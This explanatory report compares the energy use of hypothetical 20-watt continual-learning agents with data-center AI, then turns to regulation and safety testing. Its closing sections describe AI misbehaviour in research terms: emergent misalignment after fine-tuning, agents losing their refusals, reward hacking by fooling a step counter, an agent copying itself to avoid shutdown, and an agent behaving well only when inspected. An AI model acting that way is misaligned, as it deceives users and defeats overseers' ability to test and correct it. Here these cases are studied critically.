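Comparing Oak Lab's 20 watts with gigawatts is misleading because 20 watts would run one agent, while a gigawatt runs a service that many people share. A gigawatt divided among 50 million people is also 20 watts per person.

### Power per person

Dividing OpenAI's capacity by its number of users shows that actual services use less than that. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion in December.

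The research firm Gartner expects data centers to use a total of 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Servers built for AI account for 31% of that, or 175 terawatt-hours, about as much as a billion 20-watt agents would use in a year. Cooling takes another 195 terawatt-hours. Including their share of the cooling, the AI servers would use about 270 terawatt-hours, an average of roughly 30 gigawatts.

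| What the power covers | Power | Weekly users | Watts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 0.9 billion | 2.1 |
| OpenAI, inference only, at a third of the total | 0.6 GW | 0.9 billion | 0.7 |
| OpenAI, forecast for the end of 2026 | 5–6 GW | 1.2 billion | 4–5 |
| All AI servers, 2026 | 30 GW | at least 1.2 billion | at most 25 |

The last row uses ChatGPT's audience because nobody has a reliable count of everyone who uses AI. That row also includes power for tasks such as choosing advertisements. The OpenAI rows are the better comparison, although OpenAI's computers serve businesses as well as ChatGPT users. Running a 20-watt agent constantly for each user would take four to ten times the power per user that OpenAI has or expects to have.

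These averages include both people who ask two questions a week and programmers who run agents all day. Whether a personal agent would save energy depends on what its owner would otherwise use a data center for.

### What a day at 20 watts would buy

An agent that runs all day on 20 watts uses 480 watt-hours, about 1.7% of the 29,000 watt-hours that Ostrovsky gives for an average American household.

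Elsworth, Huang and colleagues found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. At 20 watts, the agent would use as much energy in a day as 2,000 such prompts. Google's researchers measured the power going into the machines that serve Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The AI chips took 0.14 watt-hours, processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and power conversion 0.02. Because the figure includes this overhead, it is reasonably comparable with a meter reading at the wall socket. But it leaves out training, and the average prompt probably takes more energy than the median one because a few long requests use a lot.

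Other estimates for chat are similar. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, gives a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query to a large model. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy for developing the model. At that rate, 480 watt-hours a day would cover 800 messages, far more than almost anyone sends.

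Longer tasks change the comparison. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them all to include a data center's chips, servers and cooling, but not its idle machines. The table shows how long a 20-watt agent could run on the energy each task uses.

| Task in a data center | Energy | Running time at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
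| One image | 1.2 Wh | 4 minutes |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 9 minutes |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 6 hours |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days |

Someone who gives a data-center agent more than about three tasks a day already uses more energy than a 20-watt agent would, while someone who only chats uses far less. The comparison assumes the 20-watt agent could do the same work in a day, which nobody can know yet.

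### Why agent tasks use so much energy

The figures for coding agents are the least certain in Bahi's collection because they come from the records of two people. One of them, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, analyzed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. He estimates that the calls used about 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. That is about 150 watt-hours per prompt and 3 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of about 125 watts.

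The other is Simon Couch. Willison reported his estimate that a day of his heavy use takes as much energy as 4,400 ordinary queries, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours at 0.3 watt-hours each. His median session took 41 watt-hours, compared with Hausfather's 600. But Hausfather's sessions processed around ten million tokens and Couch's about 600,000, so their energy per token is nearly the same. Their figures differ mainly because Hausfather gives his agents much more to do.

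Almost all of these tokens are repeats. Each time an agent runs a command or opens a file, the model goes back over everything in the session so far. The data center keeps the results of its earlier processing in memory, a technique called caching, so that it doesn't have to process the old text from the beginning. It still has to read those stored results for every new token. If the context contains $T_{\text{ctx}}$ tokens and the model writes $T_{\text{out}}$ new ones, the number of stored entries it reads is roughly

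$$T_{\text{ctx}} \times T_{\text{out}}.$$

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studied ten weeks of Claude Code use by one engineer. In a typical call, the model had about 154,000 tokens of context and wrote 389 tokens. It reread the context for each token it wrote, so it read about 60 million entries in total. The existing estimator EcoLogits, which ignores the context, gives 0.71 watt-hours for this call, while the paper's estimator, which includes the reading, gives 11.5 watt-hours.

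Over the ten weeks, the two methods give about 10 and 250 kilowatt-hours, or averages of 6 and 148 watts. A 20-watt agent would therefore have used over three times as much power as the data center used for this engineer by the first method, or about a seventh as much by the second. Vartziotis and colleagues did not check either method against metered energy use for contexts this long, and according to their own checks, the higher figure is at or near the top of the plausible range. At Hausfather's energy per token, the same work would have averaged about 31 watts, which is probably a better guess than either extreme and is fairly close to the agent's 20 watts.

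The model has to reread its context partly because its weights are fixed, so whatever it learns about a project must stay in that context. An agent that learned the project's layout and conventions could work with a shorter context. The researchers estimate that starting every task with an empty context would have cut the engineer's energy use by up to 60%, if the agent had lost nothing it needed. This potential saving is a better energy argument for continual learning than the comparison with gigawatts, although developers can already get some of it by clearing or summarizing old context.

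Small models can already do some agent work on little energy. In *AgentStop* (2026), researchers ran a coding agent on a consumer device, using a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. Failed attempts at real software problems took about 3 watt-hours each, the energy a 20-watt agent uses in nine minutes. That is a fiftieth of Hausfather's figure per prompt, but those attempts failed, and his tasks were probably much longer. Energy per completed task would be the useful measure, but none of these sources gives it for the same work on both kinds of machine.

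### Idle hours, cooling and making the chips

A data center can give a computer to another user when the first user stops typing. Elsworth and colleagues found that idle machines accounted for only about 10% of the energy per prompt. A personal agent's hardware serves only its owner. If a 20-watt agent runs all day and its owner needs it for two hours, it uses 440 of its 480 watt-hours during the other 22. The agent may learn something useful in those hours, but an assistant that handles letters and calendars will have few new experiences at night.

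Switching the agent to a sleep mode would reduce its daily energy use. If it drew 20 watts for two hours and then 5 watts to keep three terabytes of memory powered for the other 22, it would use 150 watt-hours a day, 110 of them in sleep mode. Saving the weights to flash storage first would cut the sleep power to nearly zero.

Cooling adds little to the power use of either kind of machine. A 20-watt device needs a small fan at most. Google's data centers use an average of 9% more power than their computers alone, so running the agent in one would take about 22 watts.

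Hardware manufacturing could account for a much larger share of emissions for a personal agent than for data-center AI. For the median Gemini prompt, Elsworth and colleagues attribute 0.023 grams of carbon dioxide to electricity and 0.010 grams to other sources, mainly chip manufacturing. Those other sources make up 30% of the total, but the electricity figure includes credit for the clean power Google buys. At the average emissions of the grids Google uses, their share would be about 11%. In the coding records Vartziotis and colleagues studied, manufacturing accounted for under 2%.

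Manufacturing would probably account for a much higher share of the emissions of an Oak agent with three terabytes of memory. If making a gigabyte of DRAM emits 50 to 200 grams of carbon dioxide, a rough assumption for recent chips, making the memory alone would emit 150 to 600 kilograms. Running the agent for a year on American electricity with average emissions would emit about 67 kilograms, so making the memory would emit as much as running the agent for two to nine years.

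The difference in money is larger still. Even at $5 a gigabyte, also an assumed price, three terabytes of memory would cost $15,000, while the agent's electricity would cost about $29 a year at American household prices. Most owners would therefore have little reason to care whether the agent used 20 watts or 40, but would care a lot about how much memory it needed.

### Learning together, alone or by copying

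The per-task figures leave out most of the energy used for learning. A company that trains one model for everyone uses that energy once. The previous section estimated that training Grok 4 took about 320 gigawatt-hours. Divided among a billion people, that is 0.32 kilowatt-hours each, as much as a 20-watt agent uses in 16 hours.

An agent that learned alone for five years would use 876 kilowatt-hours. A shared training run of $E_T$ takes less energy than $N$ agents that each learn alone with energy $E_L$ when

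$$N > \frac{E_T}{E_L} = \frac{320{,}000{,}000\ \text{kWh}}{876\ \text{kWh}} \approx 365{,}000.$$

With more than 365,000 users, a shared training run uses less energy than having each user's agent learn separately. If the individual agents needed only one year to learn, the threshold would be about 1.8 million users.

The third way is Sutton's idea of copying an experienced agent and letting the copy keep learning. He gave Sequoia Capital no energy figure for copying, but it should be small. The copy needs the learned step sizes as well as the weights, so the owner would send two or three terabytes. Sending three terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about seven hours. Two 20-watt machines would use 0.27 kilowatt-hours in that time, or an estimated 1 kilowatt-hour with an allowance for network equipment.

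| Number of agents | Shared training run | Each learns alone | One learns alone, the rest are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 million kWh | 876 kWh | 876 kWh |
| 1,000 | 320,000 kWh | 876 kWh | 1.9 kWh |
| 1 million | 320 kWh | 876 kWh | 1.0 kWh |
| 1 billion | 0.32 kWh | 876 kWh | 1.0 kWh |

By these per-agent figures, copying saves energy from the second agent onward and uses the least energy up to about 320 million agents. Above that, the shared run uses less, because its energy per user falls below the energy needed to send a copy. This limit depends on the energy assumed per copy, and would be about 1.2 billion agents at 0.27 kilowatt-hours.

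The table assumes that all three methods produce equally capable agents. This is very doubtful, because an agent that learns alone gets far less experience than a language model gets from its training data. If the first agent needs its own data-center training run, copying uses as much energy as the shared method plus 1 kilowatt-hour per agent. Copying then saves energy by letting the company skip the next training run. That saves 320 kilowatt-hours per user with a million users, but only 0.32 with a billion, which is less than the allowance for sending the copy. Copying would therefore save the most energy per user for products with few users, such as an agent for a particular type of factory robot.

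Copies also learn different things once they separate. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there would be "many minds", and Javed said that each would learn from its own experience. This suits jobs that differ from place to place, but it wastes energy when every agent needs the same lesson. If a billion agents each spent ten hours at 20 watts learning a new version of some software, they would use 200 gigawatt-hours, nearly two-thirds as much as Grok 4's training run. If one agent learned it and the others copied its weights, the others would lose what they had learned on their own. Adapters, the small sets of extra weights described in the previous section, might let agents share a lesson without replacing their other weights.

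Exact copying also requires digital weights. Analog cells are too imprecise, so each agent on an analog chip might need some retraining after the weights are copied.

### Total demand with a billion agents

One billion agents that run all year on 20 watts draw 20 gigawatts and use about 175 terawatt-hours. Their effect on total demand depends on what happens to the data centers. If AI data centers would otherwise use $D$ terawatt-hours, agents replace a share $s$ of that, $n$ is the number of agents in billions, and $c$ is a factor for cooling, the total is

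$$E = (1-s)\,D + 175\,n\,c.$$

For 2026, $D$ is about 270. Oak Lab's agent is not due before 2031, so a later year is a fairer baseline. Bahi notes that Gartner expects all data centers to use more than 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2030. Subtracting about 300 for ordinary servers and their cooling leaves roughly 900 for AI. Gartner's forecast is high compared with the International Energy Agency's, which projects 950 terawatt-hours for all data centers combined.

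In the replacement scenario, a billion people each have one agent, and these agents do half of the work that AI data centers would otherwise do. That share is generous, because the leading laboratories probably account for less than half of the world's AI computing power. In the addition scenario, people have the same billion agents but use data centers as much as before. In the hosted scenario, companies use data centers to run ten agents for each of a billion people, cooling adds 10% to the agents' energy use, and existing AI services continue.

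| Scenario | Total with 2026 data centers | Total with 2030 data centers |
|---|---|---|
| No 20-watt agents | 270 TWh | 900 TWh |
| Replacement | 310 TWh | 625 TWh |
| Addition | 445 TWh | 1,075 TWh |
| Hosted, ten agents per person | 2,200 TWh | 2,800 TWh |

Even if the agents replaced today's data centers, electricity use would rise slightly. Replacement would save energy only with fewer than about 770 million agents. By 2030 that limit would be about 2.6 billion, because data centers would be using much more electricity. If the agents slept for 22 hours a day, as in the earlier example, a billion of them would use only 55 terawatt-hours.

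Replacing data-center AI with 20-watt agents would save the most energy if heavy users switched first. If 100 million people each used as much data-center energy as Hausfather, they would use about 110 terawatt-hours a year. The same number of 20-watt agents would use 17.5 terawatt-hours.

Two things make the hosted scenario more plausible. On Hausfather's heaviest day of use, several agents worked in parallel on one analysis. Companies might also prefer to keep agents in data centers, where they can repair the hardware and control access to it. But each agent would have its own weights, so hosting them together wouldn't save energy through batching. Ten billion of them would use about 1,900 terawatt-hours a year, or nearly 7% of the electricity the world used in 2025.

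### The rebound effect

The hosted scenario is an extreme case of the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper, and the extra use cancels some or all of the saving. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the effect in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. When the extra use exceeds the saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

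Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of $k$ and the price falls by the same factor. If a price that falls by a factor of $k$ multiplies use by $k^{\varepsilon}$, total energy changes by

$$\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{old}}} = k^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

For a tenfold improvement, total energy falls by two-thirds when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1, and triples when it is 1.5.

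Cutting AI's energy use lowers its price only slightly, because electricity is a small part of the cost. If electricity makes up 5% of the price, a chip that needs none would make the service only 5% cheaper, and use would hardly change. A learning method that also needs fewer chips could lower the price a great deal. So Oak Lab's hardware savings alone would probably increase use only slightly, while its algorithms, if they worked, could increase it a lot.

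In their 2025 paper *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argue that efficiency figures for single tasks can't establish whether AI's total impact will fall, because they leave out how people and companies respond to efficiency gains. They rely more on reasoning and examples from earlier technologies than on measurements of AI. Hausfather reports that Nvidia's data-center chips have become about 150 times as efficient since 2016, yet AI's total energy use has grown. He argues that if efficiency were going to reduce total use, it would have done so by now.

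More recent figures fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chips became better suited to running agents, and companies still bought many more chips. It also reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, even though the price of a given level of performance is falling quickly.

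But growth after an efficiency gain doesn't prove that the gain caused it. Models also became much better over these years, and people would probably have used them more even at a constant price. Estimating $\varepsilon$ would require separating the two effects, which none of these figures does.

There is also evidence against a full rebound. Eric Masanet and colleagues calculated in 2020 that data centers did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. Oviedo and colleagues expect something similar to be possible for AI. They estimate that better models, software and hardware could together cut energy use 8- to 20-fold, which would help keep demand manageable.

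Simple chat may already have followed this path. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Gemini's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. By Ostrovsky's figures, ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about 20-fold between 2023 and June 2026. The figures cover different products, but they suggest that total energy for chat could have fallen if people had kept asking the same kinds of questions. At Bahi's figure for energy per answer, a billion short answers a day use an average of only 14 megawatts.

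People have started to replace short questions with requests that use more energy. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that if one query in ten needs long reasoning, total energy use can more than double. Agents have a larger effect, because one agent task uses about 440 times as much energy as a short answer. If 4.3% of requests changed from short answers to agent tasks, the extra energy use would cancel a 20-fold gain in efficiency.

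This matters for Oak Lab because its agents would work without waiting for prompts. Having to read the answers limits how much people use chat, but an agent can work without anyone reading everything it does. The price of memory would limit demand at first. Few people would buy ten agents at $15,000 each, though many might at $150.

### Data-center AI is getting cheaper too

The AI that Oak Lab is competing with is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the price has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, about 725 times less.

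The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. It falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Prices would then fall partly because profit margins shrink, and energy use may fall more slowly than prices. It is also easier to lower the price of answering test questions than of doing long, open-ended work.

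Even a much slower improvement would change the comparison by the time Oak Lab hopes to reach its target. If the energy a data-center agent uses per task halved every year, it would fall from 150 watt-hours in 2026 to about 4.7 in 2031 and 0.15 in 2036. A 20-watt agent uses 480 watt-hours a day, which is enough for about three of these data-center tasks now and would be enough for about 100 in 2031 and more than 3,000 in 2036.

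## What low-power learning would mean for AI rules and safety tests

Several governments use the amount of computation that goes into training a model to judge how dangerous it might be. Developers can calculate this figure before there is a model to test, and more computation has reliably produced more capable language models. An agent that learned well on 20 watts would be capable without much computation. No such agent exists, but today's rules may still be in force in the early 2030s, when Oak Lab hopes to build one.

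### Training thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026. The Commission's guidelines also use $10^{23}$ FLOP as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

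California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The heaviest duties under both laws, such as publishing a safety plan, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The US government also used this figure in a January 2025 export rule, which required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements in the rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

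By the earlier power budget, an agent that updates a trillion weights ten times a second performs 60 trillion FLOP a second. It would reach the EU threshold after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 10^{13}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5{,}300\ \text{years}.$$

| Rule | Threshold | Time for one agent to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | $10^{23}$ FLOP | 53 years |
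| EU AI Act, systemic risk | $10^{25}$ FLOP | 5,300 years |
| California and New York | $10^{26}$ operations | 53,000 years |

An agent that used only 1% of its weights at a time would take about a hundred times as long. A human brain would also stay under the thresholds. Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough to match a brain. At that rate, thirty years of life comes to about $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

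The thresholds could still cover an Oak agent that began with a large training run in a data center, an approach Javed does not object to. They are harder to apply when agents pool their learning. A million agents would together perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in two days. If they regularly merged what they had learned into one set of weights, a regulator could reasonably count all of that computation as training for a single model. If each agent kept its own weights, each would be a separate model far below the threshold.

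The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the AI Act's threshold for training computation, based on factors such as its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and how many people use it. Other parts of the Act apply based on what a system does, such as screening job applicants, regardless of how much computation it took to train. The Act could therefore cover a capable 20-watt agent, but someone would have to notice what it could do before the Commission could designate it a systemic risk.

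### Chip controls

US export rules restrict hardware instead of models. They score a chip by multiplying its rated speed $T$, in trillions of operations a second, by the length $b$ of the numbers it works on, in bits:

$$\text{score} = T \times b.$$

The main export control, as the Commerce Department defined it in October 2023, covers chips with a processing-performance score of 4,800 or more, plus some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000. A chip just fast enough for the Oak agent's 60 trillion 8-bit operations a second would score 480. The controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, but not the ordinary low-power DRAM in the earlier power budget.

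The government has adjusted these rules several times in 2026. In January it began reviewing applications to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires an outside laboratory to check every shipment and the buyer to screen out unauthorized remote users. Guidance in May confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a license even for chips they receive in other countries, Greenberg Traurig reports.

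The November rule deals with companies that rent chips instead of buying them. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect after 90 days, but Morrison Foerster's later and more authoritative notice says it took effect on publication, 19 November.

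These controls would do little to slow a company that needed only 20 watts per agent. It could use the kind of chips used in phones and would have no reason to rent a distant data center. The controls would still limit how many experiments it could run while looking for a learning method.

### The small-hardware argument

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects a more drastic change than Oak Lab promises. He guesses that once researchers find a learning algorithm comparable to the human cortex's, human-level AI will need about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card, even to learn from scratch. In a two-part essay from June 2025 (the second part is *Foom & Doom 2*), he argues that such an algorithm must exist because the cortex is a fairly uniform learning system that starts out knowing very little, yet people have used it to invent farming, science and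 rockets. He doubts that language models contain this algorithm.

Such a card draws several hundred watts, so his guess is for a system that uses more power than Oak Lab's target but is much more capable. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system. Knowing where every large data center is would then help governments only a little. He also expects little warning, because going from a method that seems irrelevant to one that outperforms people at almost everything might take zero to two years.

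Critics reply that weaker versions of a much better method would probably arrive first. Evolution builds brains through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate improvements. Engineers could find and sell some of these before finding the rest. Companies could also add them to language models, making the change more gradual. Javed expects Oak Lab's results to get worse before they get better, which fits either view.

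Memory is another difficulty. If a brain has $10^{14}$ synapses and a program needs one byte for each, the program needs 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times what a top gaming graphics card holds. Byrnes could answer that a program doesn't need to copy every synapse, but nobody knows how many it could leave out.

Events since 2025 have weakened one part of his case. He expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, and he compared finding the undiscovered algorithm to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that was then unsolved. Mathematicians and AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Language models might therefore help to find a more efficient learning method, and the companies with the most computing power would then have a good chance of finding it first. The argument from the cortex still holds, but it establishes only that an efficient method is possible,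 not when someone will find one or whether Sutton's approach will lead to it.

### Who would gain most

Even if a small laboratory found the method, large companies could use it too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ a developer spends on computation:

$$p = f_a\bigl(f_h(i)\bigr).$$

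Here $f_h$ converts money into operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve $f_h$, and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Either improvement lets more people reach a given level of performance, which the researchers call the access effect. It also raises the performance each developer can achieve with a fixed budget, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a new method makes training a thousand times more efficient. A laboratory with $1 million can then train a model that used to cost $1 billion, and one with $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion. If dangerous abilities, such as skill at designing biological weapons, appear only at high performance, the richer laboratory will probably encounter them first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers helps with the most severe risks, at least for a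 time.

That time can be short. They cite an image-recognition task for which training a model cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At the same rate, a dangerous ability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost about $5 million four years later. They want governments and large developers to use this time to share information and build defenses, for example by having the strongest models find software flaws before weaker ones can exploit them. They warn that defense may be much harder in biology.

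Pilz and colleagues' model fits Oak Lab's approach less well than it fits language models, because it assumes that more computation keeps improving performance. A company with a gigawatt couldn't speed up a single agent's stream of experience, but it could build a larger network, let the agent plan further ahead, or run many agents and try to combine what they learn. No one knows how much these options would help. A small developer could keep pace if they helped little, or if performance at the job had a natural ceiling, as it probably does for delivering parcels. Pilz and colleagues also begin by assuming that everyone gets access to the improvement. If Oak Lab kept its method secret, a small company could be the first to reach a dangerous ability, and the existing thresholds would not require it to tell anyone.

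### Testing something that keeps changing

Before releasing a language model, a developer can check whether it will help with a cyberattack or deceive its users. Every released copy has the same weights, so the results apply to all of them, although new tools and instructions can still change what a copy does. An Oak agent would keep changing its weights, so by the end of its first week the test results would describe an earlier version.

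Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it after training and then freeze it. He said an agent that keeps learning has to stay coherent by itself instead of "drifting off into crazy land", and he called this Oak Lab's biggest ambition. He was talking about knowledge, but the same drift could affect an agent's goals.

Byrnes adds that a test of what a learning agent can do is unreliable even if nothing goes wrong, because the agent may fail to understand something on the day of the test and work it out a month later. *Foom & Doom 2* lists open-ended autonomous learning as a source of severe safety problems separate from badly chosen rewards.

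A little training can change a language model's behavior in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave people. An Oak agent would take 6,000 time steps in ten minutes. The comparison is loose, since the researchers chose harmful examples and did not use the separate step sizes that Sutton relies on to protect old knowledge. Those step sizes might limit such a change, but no one has tested whether they do.

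An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shuai Shao and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that improve by several methods, including storing records of their past work. One coding agent refused about 99% of harmful requests at first, but only about 54% after it had built up these records.

Differences between copies make testing harder still. Suppose a company has a million agents that have learned separately, and an inspector tests $n$ of them at random and finds no dangerous one. If a share $p$ of all the agents is dangerous, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest share the test can't rule out:

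$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an inspector tests 300 of a million agents and finds none dangerous, up to 1% of them, or 10,000, could still be dangerous. To get that number below 100, the inspector would have to test about 30,000, and the result would start to go out of date as soon as the agents went back to work and began learning again. If the agents were identical copies that no longer learned, testing one thoroughly would be enough.

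### Rewards and Sutton's view of risk

What an agent learns to do depends on its reward. In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, proposed calculating rewards from measurements of the world and letting users steer those rewards. If a user asks for help getting fit, a network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust how much each counts based on the user's satisfaction.

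In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) replied that an agent can raise such measurements without doing what the user wants. For example, it could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the program gives one point per thousand steps, the agent gets 8 points a day from a user who walks 8,000 steps, but about 259 from a shaker that triggers the counter three times a second. Asking the user for feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a capable agent could also manipulate or force the feedback.

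Byrnes also points out that agents of this kind plan with a learned estimate of future reward, which the actual reward corrects only after they act. Sutton's OaK design works this way. A robot that chooses a slow street can learn from the correction, but it comes too late if an agent has already copied itself to another computer to avoid being switched off. For now, programmers who see bad behavior can stop the agent and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work, and to produce impressive products, until an agent plans well enough to anticipate the programmers and hide what it is doing.

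His strongest claim is that such an agent would by default not care whether people live or die, and would act kindly only while that served its goals. Language models pick up human habits from human text, and most people have social instincts, but an agent trained on measurements alone would have neither. He thinks a reward that avoids this probably exists but that nobody has found it. Much of his argument relies on analogies with people, and no one can yet test it on an agent as capable as those he describes. Still, he identifies a real gap in the proposal, which gives no reason to expect that adjusting the mix of measurements would remove the incentive to cheat.

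Silver and Sutton are more hopeful. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they accept that agents with long-term plans may be harder to control, but suggest that continual learning could also make them safer. An agent could notice that its actions were causing distress and adjust, which a frozen model could not. They also expect slow real-world processes, such as medical trials, to hold back reckless progress. The argument about distress is a good one for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's concern about an agent that notices the distress and has no reason to care.

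Sutton thinks people worry too much about AI and try too hard to control it. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he said of threatening AIs, "They don't even exist yet. And already we're worried." Byrnes objects that Sutton can't dismiss predictions of how future agents will behave, since Sutton himself predicts how they will learn. In other talks Sutton has compared calls for central control of AI to calls for central control of people, and argued for cooperation between many agents with different goals.

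Sutton also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people augmented by it, because no one governs the whole world and the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources over time. He said people could see these successors as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Sutton denies that he is arguing for human extinction. When Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital asked whether people would become irrelevant, he said he didn't think so at all, and he expects the world to become more interesting for them. Neither Sutton nor Javed described in the interview with Lin how Oak Lab would test or restrain an agent.

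### Ways to test after release

Medical device regulators have gone furthest in dealing with software that changes in use. In guidance reissued in August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The plan lists the changes, explains how the manufacturer will test each one, and assesses the risks. It can allow different changes for different hospitals or patients, which resembles copies of an agent learning separately. The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of a high-risk system that keeps learning if it changes substantially in ways its developer didn't specify at the start. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later.

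Setting limits in advance on what an agent may learn would suit one that adjusts a building's heating. The manufacturer could let it learn anything that kept rooms between 18 and 24 degrees and have a separate device enforce those limits. This approach wouldn't suit a general assistant, whose purpose is to learn things that nobody listed in advance.

A second approach repeats the tests at set points. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, asks developers to run lighter evaluations at triggers such as elapsed time or added training computation. Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 required a full new assessment when a model's effective computation had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated tuning and similar improvements. The fourfold threshold is relative, so it works for small agents as well as large ones. Under it, an agent that learned at a constant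 rate and had its first test after one day would be due again on days 4, 16, 64 and 256. The six-month limit would take over as these gaps lengthened. That limit matters most for copies, which start with the computation total of the agent they were copied from and might otherwise go years without a test.

Developers could also run two copies of the agent. One would act using approved weights while the other learned from the same experience, and the new weights would replace the old ones only after passing a test. Cursor already delays its updates by a couple of hours to collect data, so a delay for testing is feasible for some products. But the second copy would need another terabyte or more of memory, and waiting for approval would prevent the agent from learning in real time as Oak Lab intends.

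Whichever testing schedule a regulator chose, inspectors should test a copy of the agent with learning switched on, because a frozen copy can't show what the agent would learn next. They should then delete that copy. If the agent kept what it learned during inspections, it could learn to recognize them and behave well only when inspected.
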